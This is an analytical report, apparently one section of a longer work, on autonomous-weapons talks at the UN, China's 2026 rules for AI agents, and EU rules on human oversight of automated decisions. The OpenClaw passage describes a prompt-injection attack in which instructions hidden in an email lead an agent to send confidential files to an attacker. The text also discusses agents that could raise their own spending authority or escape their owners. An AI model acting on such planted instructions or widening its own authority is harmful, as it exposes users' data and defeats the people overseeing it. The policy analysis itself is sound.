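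The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a proposal. This rule helps keep the major military powers taking part, because they cannot be outvoted, but it also makes new law very rare. The Guardian, as relayed by Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, reported that the forum had adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. This is true except for a 2003 protocol that deals mainly with clearing unexploded munitions. The last weapon the members agreed to ban outright was the blinding laser, in 1995, before armies depended on it.

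States frustrated by slow talks can negotiate a treaty outside them. They did this for cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China did not join.

In September 2026, a group of government experts finished three years of work on autonomous weapons with a report that every member accepted. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. It also includes restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with that law.

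The United States and Russia were among the states that weakened the text. The final version leaves out references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also refers only to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, while earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole.

RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike. Both governments could thus accept human control as a general principle, but not a rule requiring it for each target.

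### The conference of November 2026

The members hold a review conference every five years, and the next one opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Supporters of a treaty had already won a large majority in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. On 29 October, 163 states voted there for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

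The American vote was a change from 2023. According to United Nations records, 164 states voted in favour in the committee's first vote on autonomous weapons that year, 5 voted against and 8 abstained. The United States neither voted against nor abstained. But the 2023 resolution was mostly a request for governments' views and a report, which was easier to support than a call to negotiate rules, so American policy on the weapons themselves may have shifted less than the votes suggest.

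Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to start negotiating binding rules. RBC-Ukraine, citing the Guardian, reports that they hoped to agree on a treaty within a year. The United States had proposed in October to spend five years on a non-binding instrument.

Russia held up the conference before anyone could debate either proposal. On the first day it objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, which prevented the members from adopting an agenda. The delegations had to meet informally for most of the week. Campaigners quoted in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. On the substance, Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already regulates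 these weapons, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*.

Russia was not alone in opposing a treaty. Notizie.it's *Armi autonome letali* (2026) quotes a Brazilian diplomat as saying, "You can blame Russia, but they are not the only ones," and reports the diplomat's view that some states were hiding behind Russia. Two EU diplomats said the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

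Reports differ about France and Germany. The Guardian listed both among the states that wanted a non-binding agreement. But according to Notizie.it, France proposed a document with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany suggested an "international instrument" as an alternative to a binding protocol. In October, France had also joined 49 other countries in calling human control over the use of force urgent. France is therefore better described as supporting some rules than as opposing all of them.

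At talks that ended on 21 November, the members agreed that the expert group would spend 2027 and 2028 on the "elaboration" of an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president, explains in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate". The experts, who must work by consensus, will recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028. It could become a binding protocol, but the mandate does not require one.

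Counts of the states that supported binding rules range from 95 to a little over 100. Several of their leaders softened their position in the last hours because they feared the talks would end without an agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Both have a point, since the members had never before agreed to develop an instrument on these weapons, but a state that wants to avoid binding rules can still block them in 2028.

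The supporters could instead take the matter to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto and a majority could write a treaty quickly. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says governments can agree on treaties in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine. A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel could stop many smaller states from buying autonomous weapons and might make using them shameful, but it would not bind some of the countries most likely to use them.

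### What each state would ban

Agreement on a ban also depends on which weapons it covers. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets based on sensor data rather than human input. This definition is close to the one in US policy and covers weapons that armies have owned for decades. Like the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch would prohibit some of these weapons, including those that target people, and regulate the rest.

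China's definition is much narrower. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets.
- It learns by interacting with its surroundings, and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what humans expected.

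In 2022 China used the same features to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it said states should prohibit. It called highly autonomous weapons "acceptable" if they remain under human control, including a human's ability to suspend them at any time.

A weapon is unacceptable in China's sense only if it has all of these features. A drone that hunts for enemy soldiers and chooses which of them to kill without asking anyone would not qualify if an operator could recall it, or if its software stayed the same during the mission. To fall under the ban, it would also have to be unstoppable, indiscriminate and able to develop by itself. No army is known to have such a weapon, and a commander would have little use for one.

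The table applies three definitions to four weapons. The last two columns are an interpretation, because the campaigners and China have not classified these weapons themselves.

| Weapon | Autonomous under US policy? | Autonomous for campaigners? | "Unacceptable" for China? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone that steers itself into a vehicle its pilot has chosen | No | Probably not | No |
| Harpy, which attacks any radar that matches its library | Yes | Yes | No |
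| Drone that searches for soldiers and attacks those it finds, but which an operator can recall | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weapon that kills indiscriminately, learns new abilities and cannot be stopped | Yes | Yes | Yes |

China can therefore call for a ban without giving up anything it is known to field. This fits its behaviour in 2026, when it abstained in October but the Guardian counted it in November among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, calls the Chinese position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. According to Excélsior, she notes that China says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured".

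Other states have used narrow definitions too. Russia has defined lethal autonomous weapons as unmanned systems "other than ordnance", which could exclude a drone that destroys itself when it hits its target. British military doctrine used to reserve the word "autonomous" for machines that can understand a commander's higher-level intent. Britain could therefore say it had no plans to develop autonomous weapons while remaining free to develop most of what other countries meant by the term.

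A narrow definition can have a legitimate purpose. A weapon that nobody can stop and that changes in ways its makers did not expect would be more dangerous than a Harpy, and it makes sense to ban it before anyone builds it. China's list also comes closer than the American definition to describing an AI independent of a principal. But a state that proposes to ban only such weapons does not offer to restrict the ones it is likely to use in its next war.

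### What drones do in Ukraine

The best evidence about autonomy in current warfare comes from Ukraine, where both sides use enormous numbers of drones and jam each other's radio signals. Pilots usually fly attack drones by watching video from the drone's camera, and jamming often cuts the video link near the target.

Autonomous terminal guidance lets a drone complete an attack without a radio link. The pilot finds a target, such as a truck, and marks it on the screen. Software on the drone then follows the target in the camera image and steers towards it. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, reported in 2025 that such technology could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. These figures come partly from people who build or use the drones, and conditions at the front vary, but even a much smaller improvement would be valuable to an army.

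Ukraine and Russia almost certainly use terminal guidance, which lets a drone operate autonomously for the last few hundred metres. During that time, the pilot may be unable to call off the attack if a civilian comes into view. Under US policy, the drone is still only semi-autonomous because a human chose the target.

How often drones choose their own targets is much less certain. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out attacks without human involvement on a small scale, but Saker was selling the drones and had a commercial interest in the claim. The strongest claim about Russian drones concerns the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence calls autonomous. In 2025 Ukrainian intelligence reported that the V2U carried a computer module made by the American company Nvidia. The module shows that the drone could run demanding image-recognition software,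 but it doesn't show that the software selected the target in a particular attack.

Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflicts but that armies had not deployed them widely, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. RBC-Ukraine reports that operators in Ukraine increasingly assign tasks to groups of drones instead of piloting each one. Manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator while humans continue to decide on strikes.

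More evidence of this kind may not settle the matter. A video of an explosion looks the same whether a pilot or a program picked the target, and the drone usually destroys itself in the attack. An army can also switch between human and automated targeting with a software update. Ukraine has a reason to accuse Russia of using autonomous weapons, which Russia has a reason to deny.

Antena 3 reports that Israel and the United States used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes during the wars in Gaza and Iran, and that the Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. A system that recommends targets to a person is not an autonomous weapon under any of the definitions in the table. The requirement that a human check AI-identified targets would have applied to such systems, but the American and Russian delegations struck it out in September. For these systems,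 that deletion may matter more than whether the 2028 instrument is binding.

### Why launch was easier to agree on

The nuclear promises were easier to make partly because they required less. Biden and Xi agreed on a principle, whereas the seven states in Geneva wanted binding rules. When other countries put a stronger text on nuclear weapons to a vote, the United States, Britain, France and Russia opposed it. In September 2026, the same powers accepted in Geneva that lawful use of autonomous weapons requires human control and judgment. On both subjects, the major powers have endorsed human control in general terms and resisted more detailed demands from others.

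The nuclear promise specifies a particular decision that humans must make, but the powers have refused to specify one for conventional attacks. The difficulty of verification cannot explain this difference, since the software in a nuclear command post is no easier to check than the software in a drone.

The risks and benefits explain it better. As in the two-state example, a state has most reason to keep human approval where speed gains little and a mistake would be catastrophic. A decision to use nuclear weapons would be extremely rare, and a state with missiles on submarines does not have to make it within minutes. In Ukraine, an army makes thousands of small attacks, each of which does limited harm if it goes wrong, and a drone that needs its pilot until the last second will often miss.

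Timing also affects what states will agree to. As far as is publicly known, no nuclear power had handed the launch decision to a machine by 2024, so the promise to keep that decision with humans required nobody to dismantle anything. The ban on blinding lasers was similar in this respect. But two armies at war already have terminal guidance, and a state that fears attack would be reluctant to give up the next version. This supports the campaigners' view that rules will become harder to agree on as the weapons spread, but it may already be too late to ban some of them.

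Russia's conduct is probably only part of the explanation. Russia was quarrelling with the European Union about Ukraine, and the conference might have gone more smoothly without the war. Diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegation, unlike the Russian one, was looking for a statement that everyone could accept. However, the United States, Britain and others also opposed binding rules, so a friendlier conference would probably have produced a better mandate but not a treaty.

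The next agreement on autonomous weapons may look more like the one the United States and China reached in Lima. During the week of the Geneva conference, the United States said that Trump and Xi had used their meetings to discuss the need for human control over autonomous weapons. A joint statement would be quicker than a protocol, and each side could keep its own definition.

Within the convention, the most likely ban is on weapons that nobody can stop. China already says it wants one, and the limits on time and area in US policy reflect a similar concern, although the American military may accept being unable to recall a missile for a few minutes. Such a ban would be the first international law against a form of independence from a principal, but it would still allow every drone now known to be flying over Ukraine.

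## China's rules for AI agents

China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons covers only machines that nobody can stop, and its policy on civilian AI agents is similar. On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China), its economic planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. The Opinions let agents make some decisions on their own, as long as users can overrule them, and promote the use of agents across the economy and the government.

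### Three classes of decision

The Opinions define agents as intelligent systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Under this definition, an agent must have operational autonomy, so a ban on that autonomy would be a ban on agents. The definition does not mention whether an agent may choose its own goals.

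A Cyberspace Administration official told reporters that agents' high autonomy and wide permissions had created risks of privacy leaks, unauthorized actions and loss of control, according to Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). The Opinions respond by dividing decisions into three classes:

- Decisions that only the user may take.
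- Decisions that the agent may take if the user authorizes them.
- Decisions that the agent may take by itself.

An agent must not exceed what its user has authorized. Users must also keep "the right to know and the ultimate decision-making authority over autonomous agent actions".

The three bodies did not assign specific acts to these classes and left the boundaries to be worked out later. The table illustrates one way someone might sort the acts of a shopping agent.

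| Act | Possible class | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the price of a kettle in ten shops | Agent alone | It costs nothing, and the user can ignore the result |
| Order the kettle | User's authorization | It spends the user's money, and returning the kettle takes effort |
| Raise the daily payment limit from 500 to 5,000 yuan | User only | An agent that could raise its own limit could give itself permission to spend more |

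If the agent could change the payment limit, the limit would no longer restrain it. A rule that keeps agents within their authorization must therefore prevent them from deciding at least how much authority they have.

The second class is hard to apply when a user gives a general instruction, such as to reorder coffee whenever the price falls below 60 yuan. Each order could count as authorized, because the user gave the instruction, or as autonomous, because nobody approved that particular order. A company that wants its agent to act quickly will prefer broad authorizations, and the Opinions do not limit how broad they can be.

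It is also unclear what "ultimate" authority over an autonomous action means. It could mean a chance to cancel an order before the agent pays, a right to reverse it afterward, or just the ability to switch the agent off. A chance to cancel would protect the user from a single bad purchase, while switching the agent off would only prevent more of them. The definition of "controllable" in the American memorandum NSPM-11 is unclear in the same way.

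Some Chinese practice has been stricter than the Opinions. In December 2025, the team behind ByteDance's AI assistant Doubao said its phone agent would not make payments or verify identity for users, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. In Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）*, Chinese lawyers advise companies to require a second authorization before an agent makes a payment or changes permissions, or to have a human do it instead. They also advise companies to check whether these approvals work, because automation bias can lead employees to click "confirm" mechanically.

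The user has final authority over the agent but remains subject to the state. The three classes apply only within the limits of law, social morality and ethical norms, and the Opinions call for agents' behaviour to conform to "mainstream societal values". Chinese policy places the state above both the developer and the user from the start, whereas the Pentagon had to argue with Anthropic about who would direct Claude.

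### Tiers of control and a long list of uses

The government intends to supervise agents more or less strictly depending on where people use them and what harm they could do. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the Cyberspace Administration and the relevant regulator are to decide which uses to allow. They may require developers to file details of their agents with the authorities, submit the agents for testing and recall faulty ones. For lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies to assess their own compliance and report information, and on platforms and industry bodies to police their members.

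The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors, but they support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, which suggests that these sectors are included. Geopolitechs also expects strict treatment of agents in finance, government approvals and the courts.

These tiers do not depend directly on how autonomous an agent is. An office agent that works alone for a week could face lighter supervision than a medical agent that asks a doctor to approve every step. The tiers make sense if the aim is to limit the damage from mistakes, but they would be an odd way to restrict autonomy itself.

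Much of the text of the Opinions promotes agents, listing 19 areas of use that range from farming to public bidding. In factories, agents are to adjust production schedules and work with industrial robots. In government offices, they are to assist with administrative approvals. In courts, they are to organize case files, review evidence and draft legal documents. The Opinions describe the agents used in courts as assistants and do not propose that they decide cases. But a judge who relies on an agent's review of the evidence may have little independent basis for disagreeing with it.

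In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" opinions, which set a target of more than 70% adoption of agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The AI agent rules are partly meant to help meet the 2027 target. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by the American research centre CSET, notes that China's plan for AI in manufacturing also emphasizes agents, alongside generative AI. In October 2026, China's industry ministry (MIIT) said it wanted industrial equipment to become better at sensing, deciding and acting for itself, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】工信部：正研究起草新一代智能製造相關政策措施，加快推動AI與製造業深度融合* (2026). It also said it would promote industrial agents one at a time, as each matured.

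### What is binding, and on whom

The Opinions contain no commencement date and no penalties. Some commentators wrongly believe that they became enforceable on 15 July 2026. For example, *China activates world’s first national AI agent governance framework* (Nair, 2026) calls them one of "two binding regulations" that China activated that day.

The rules that took effect on 15 July were the Interim Measures on human-like AI, which cover services such as AI companions (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services*, 2026). For the Opinions on agents, Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued implementation opinions on standardised application and innovative development* (2026) records only their adoption on 8 May. The confusion may come from articles that discuss the documents together. For instance, *China's new AI rules*,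 by Zhao, presents rules on ethics, agents and human-like AI as three developments of July 2026, although regulators issued the ethics rules in March and the Opinions in May.

State media called the Opinions "guidelines" in Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), and Chinese lawyers call them a policy document in Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*. Under the closing section of the Opinions, the three issuing bodies and other authorities are to coordinate their work, write supporting policies and monitor progress. The Opinions mostly encourage, guide or support companies. The filing, testing and recall of agents in sensitive sectors would require regulators to act under other laws.

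No court would fine a private developer for ignoring the Opinions, but a local official or state bank has good reason to follow them. According to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the lawyer Wang Xinrui thinks they are aimed at governments, public institutions, state firms and major platforms, which now have rules for running trials and introducing agents. He expects legislation to follow.

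Enforceable duties come from other rules, and several apply to agents:

| Rule | Who must comply | Examples of duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI rules, in force since August 2023 | Companies that offer generative AI to the public | File certain services with the Cyberspace Administration |
| AI ethics review measures, issued in March 2026 | Organizations engaged in AI activities | Follow ethics review requirements |
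| Human-like AI measures, in force since July 2026 | Providers of services that imitate people for sustained emotional interaction | Assess safety and report to the authorities |
| MIIT notice on devices with agents, issued in November 2026 | Phone makers, agent developers and app stores | Test agents with devices and manage upgrades and distribution |

China's ethics rules come closest to treating autonomy itself as a risk. Its general rules on ethics review in science, in force since December 2023, require outside experts to re-examine projects that develop highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health. In March 2026, China added ethics rules specifically for AI. A review can delay or change a project, but neither set of rules bans autonomous systems.

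Ordinary law also applies when an agent causes harm. The Mondaq lawyers explain that if a company's agent makes an unauthorized payment, the company may face a dispute over whether the payment binds it. They add that a company may be liable for leaked data if it gave the agent excessive permissions. These risks give companies a reason to limit their agents before the government requires it.

### The limits on OpenClaw

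The state has been more cautious about agents in its own offices. OpenClaw, an agent developed by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger and launched in November 2025, can clear a user's inbox, book restaurants and check in for flights. In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install it on office devices, according to *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star.

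Some notices barred employees from installing OpenClaw even on personal phones that used the office network, and one source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required approval before use. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify its report, according to Parashuraman (2026), *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*. But officials also acted publicly. MIIT's vulnerability database published security guidelines, and the central bank warned about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

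Security experts worried about OpenClaw because it can read private data, communicate with the outside world and encounter material written by strangers. An attacker can exploit this combination by hiding instructions in an email. When the agent reads the email, it may treat the instructions as its user's, collect confidential files and send them to the attacker. The agent can cause this harm without any goals of its own, by following the attacker's instructions.

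The limits applied to government agencies and state-owned companies, and the public could still use OpenClaw. Around the same time, local governments in cities including Shenzhen and Wuxi offered subsidies worth millions of yuan to startups that built on it, while Tencent and JD.com released their own apps. Beijing seems to have wanted to keep an untested agent away from sensitive data while the rest of the country experimented, rather than to oppose autonomous agents in general.

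Chinese authorities soon approved domestic alternatives. In April, TechNode's *Xiaomi miclaw becomes one of the first to pass China's CAICT mobile* (2026) reported that a phone agent by the electronics company Xiaomi had passed an evaluation by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. Passing this evaluation is not the same as receiving a licence, though TechNode called it regulatory approval. On 23 September, the Cyberspace Administration announced a more official step, the registration of miclaw and two other phone agents under the generative AI rules, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026).

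Government offices are also adopting agents, but on terms that keep control with higher levels of government. The Cyberspace Administration encourages offices to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting, and urges lower-level governments to use the same systems as their superiors, according to *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application*, CSET's translation of official guidance on AI models. A tender published by Shanghai Government Procurement fits this approach. The city budgeted about 66 million yuan for a set of agents and knowledge bases that its officials will share. These will run on the city's own AI platform, and work on them will continue until the end of 2027.

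### Shutting down companions and approving phones

Companies responded to the human-like AI measures before they took effect. Chen reported in *Are we human?* (2026) that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom agents in their consumer apps, Doubao and Qwen. According to China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026), Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested that they had lost their chat histories.

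These shutdowns are weak evidence that China is restricting agents that act on their own. Many of the "agents" were characters that users created to talk to, and some users complained about losing long-term companions. The measures exclude customer service bots and workplace assistants. Providers of covered services must, among other duties, assess safety and report to the provincial authorities before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion*.

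The companies may also have had commercial reasons. Doubao attributed its decision to product adjustments. An analyst quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) suggested that the companies wanted both to comply with the rules and to spend less on a business with poor prospects.

Shanghai's internet regulator has also taken down more than 14,000 agents that broke the rules, as part of a campaign against the misuse of AI applications, according to Sing Tao Headline's *AI拟人化管理办法7.15实施 豆包及通义千问同日下线智能体功能* (2026). The total does not distinguish companions from agents that carry out tasks, so it is weak evidence of what kind of autonomy officials object to.

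In December 2025, ByteDance's phone agent caused an uproar because it could see the screen and tap on it as the user would. Within days, many of China's biggest apps blocked it as a risk to data security, according to Lawfare. Private companies, not the government, were the first to restrict the agent. By late August 2026, the government had approved a phone with the Doubao assistant for use on telecom networks, and on 29 September it approved four more agent phones, according to Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access* (2026).

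On 6 November, MIIT issued a notice setting requirements for phones, tablets and wearable devices with pre-installed agents. The Chinese technology site IT Home reports that each device must undergo compatibility tests with its agent before it can receive a network access licence. The agent should carry a unique identity code. A phone maker that wants to upgrade an agent already in use must submit a plan beforehand and report to MIIT afterward, and can formally offer the new service only after an expert assessment. App stores must remove or require fixes to agents that have not passed the compatibility tests.

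The notice also addresses the dispute over agents' access to apps. App developers are to declare by electronic signature whether they allow agents to use their apps, and an agent may not access an app without that consent. An app's owner can therefore refuse to let an agent send a message or buy a ticket, even when the user wants it to and the agent is capable of doing so.

These controls are much firmer than those in the May Opinions, because a phone maker needs the licence to sell its product. They require agents to be certified and restrict what agents can access, but they do not require a person to approve each action. The review of upgrades resembles the US rule that a substantially changed autonomous weapon may need fresh approval. Both governments recognize that a software update can substantially change a system they have already approved.

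### Control that helps agents spread

When MIIT announced the November notice, it said the rules would make people trust agents more, encourage innovation and increase consumer demand, according to Xinhua. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, made a similar argument about the May Opinions. He said clear rules would reduce uncertainty for companies and create the trust society needs to use agents on a large scale, the Taiwanese financial site cnyes reported.

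This is the most convincing account of Chinese policy so far. A government that considered operational autonomy too dangerous would not set a 70% adoption target, try to make factory equipment better at deciding for itself, or guard the industry as a strategic asset. China Policy reports that Beijing blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus about two weeks before the Opinions appeared. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that Beijing proposed export limits on frontier agents in October.

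Beijing is willing to take this approach partly because it is confident that humans will still be able to stop agents. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider fears of runaway agents exaggerated, because people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and permissions, or shut it down. As in the two-state example, a state that expects to lose little by dropping human approval has less reason to insist on it. If these experts overestimate how well the limits work, China will find out only after the technology is in wide use.

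The adoption targets could also weaken the user's final authority. Asking for confirmation slows an agent and annoys its user, so officials who must raise adoption and companies that want customers both benefit if agents ask less often. On 4 November, CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and others published a voluntary pact on agents, described in Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). The pact includes mechanisms to cut off agents that behave abnormally, but it promises users final control only over "important matters", whereas the Opinions promised it over autonomous actions in general.

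China shows little sign of similar flexibility about agents that no human controls. The Opinions list loss of control among the risks to prevent, and call for tools to detect, block and undo an agent's improper behaviour. They also propose exploring a registration platform that would give agents digital identities and record information about their developers. If agents eventually needed such an identity to make payments or use other services, an agent that had escaped its owner would struggle to operate. These plans are at an early stage, and Beijing has not yet had to give up a valuable agent because users could not overrule it.

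Who can make the final decision under the Opinions also depends on who counts as the user. When a bank uses an agent to predict which borrowers will default, the bank is the user and can overrule the agent. The Opinions don't give the borrower that power, so any right to challenge the decision has to come from another law.

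## Human oversight of automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes without a human. A borrower can use it to challenge a decision by a bank's software. The EU's AI Act will also require companies to build certain systems so that people can oversee them. California and the US Department of Homeland Security have written narrower rules about firing, arrests and public benefits.

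All of these rules concern operational autonomy. A bank chooses the aim of its credit-scoring software and can switch it off, but switching it off later does little for someone who loses a mortgage because of a wrong score. The rules therefore try to involve a person in decisions about individuals.

### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

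A company may still let software decide in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorizes it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company that relies on a contract or on consent to make a fully automated decision about a person must at least let that person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The article thus allows software to act without a human in the loop in many cases, as long as a human is available afterward.

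However, Article 22 does not apply if a human takes part in the original decision, so the applicant loses the right it gives to contest that decision. This gives a company a reason to add a person who does very little. European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in 2018 with guidelines under which a token gesture does not count as human involvement and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach when it found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic.

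### When a score is already a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), had to decide what counts as the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms but refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

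The Court rejected that argument. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was fully automated, and it affected the woman significantly, because a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore itself counted as a decision when it played a "determining role" in whether someone got credit.

The Court was also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Treating the score as a decision puts the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which has the information.

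The Court called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if nobody complains, but the exceptions still apply and the ruling did not make credit scoring illegal. According to National Law Review, the Court left a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contains a valid exception. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulated only the use of scores, not their calculation.

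In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among the member states no longer included this change. Negotiations on the GDPR were still under way in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

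### The power to override and stop

*Article 14* of the AI Act (European Commission) requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include most of those that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help decide who receives public benefits.

The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits and to interpret, disregard, or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The system's provider must enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

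For most systems, Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but not that they approve each decision. This is closer to a human on the loop than in the loop. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities are exempt from this requirement if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

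Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for the first high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it shortly before then. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as credit and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The regulation also extended the powers of the EU's AI Office, including over some systems built on general-purpose models.

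The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The duty of oversight remains in place, so the delay is weak evidence that the EU has changed its mind about human control. But the EU was willing to leave people without this protection for another 16 months to spare companies some of the burden.

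Article 14 will not apply to a scoring system that a bank starts using before 2 December 2027 unless the bank later changes the system's design significantly. Public authorities do not have this exemption and must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030.

### A refusal confirmed in six seconds

Suppose a bank clerk sees an applicant's name, a score of 41, a pass mark of 50 and a recommendation to refuse the loan. She clicks "confirm" after six seconds. Whether European law treats this refusal as automated depends partly on where the score came from.

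The SCHUFA ruling applies most directly if a credit agency supplied the score. The agency's score is an automated decision if the bank nearly always refuses people with low scores. The bank's clerk makes no difference because she had no part in calculating the score. The bank's lending records would be the best evidence of how often it refuses such people. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rested on a factual finding about how heavily banks relied on the score. The same score might not count as a decision at a bank that often lent to people with low scores.

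The ruling applies less directly if the bank calculated the score itself. The Court was partly concerned that no company would have both the information and the duty to explain it, but here the bank has the information. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the ruling as covering humans who take part in a decision but almost always follow the score. That extension is plausible, but the Court decided only that the score was a decision and did not rule that a clerk's approval is irrelevant. The 2018 guidelines are a firmer basis for calling the refusal automated. The bank would have to show that the clerk considered relevant information and could have approved the loan, which would be difficult if she spent six seconds on a screen that showed only a score.

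A clerk's rate of agreement with the software is useful evidence of its influence, but poor evidence of how carefully she works. If the software recommends 1,000 refusals and 50 are mistakes, a clerk who corrects 40 of the mistakes and changes nothing else agrees with it 96% of the time. A clerk who confirms everything agrees 100% of the time. Both follow the software "in almost all cases", but the first catches 80% of its mistakes and the second catches none. An inspector could tell them apart by adding files with known mistakes to each clerk's queue and counting how many she corrects.

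Even if the refusal counts as automated, it may be lawful. The bank could argue that automation is necessary for the loan contract, or it could ask applicants for consent. The applicant could then demand human intervention, but this would help only if the clerk reviewing the refusal considered more information than the first clerk did.

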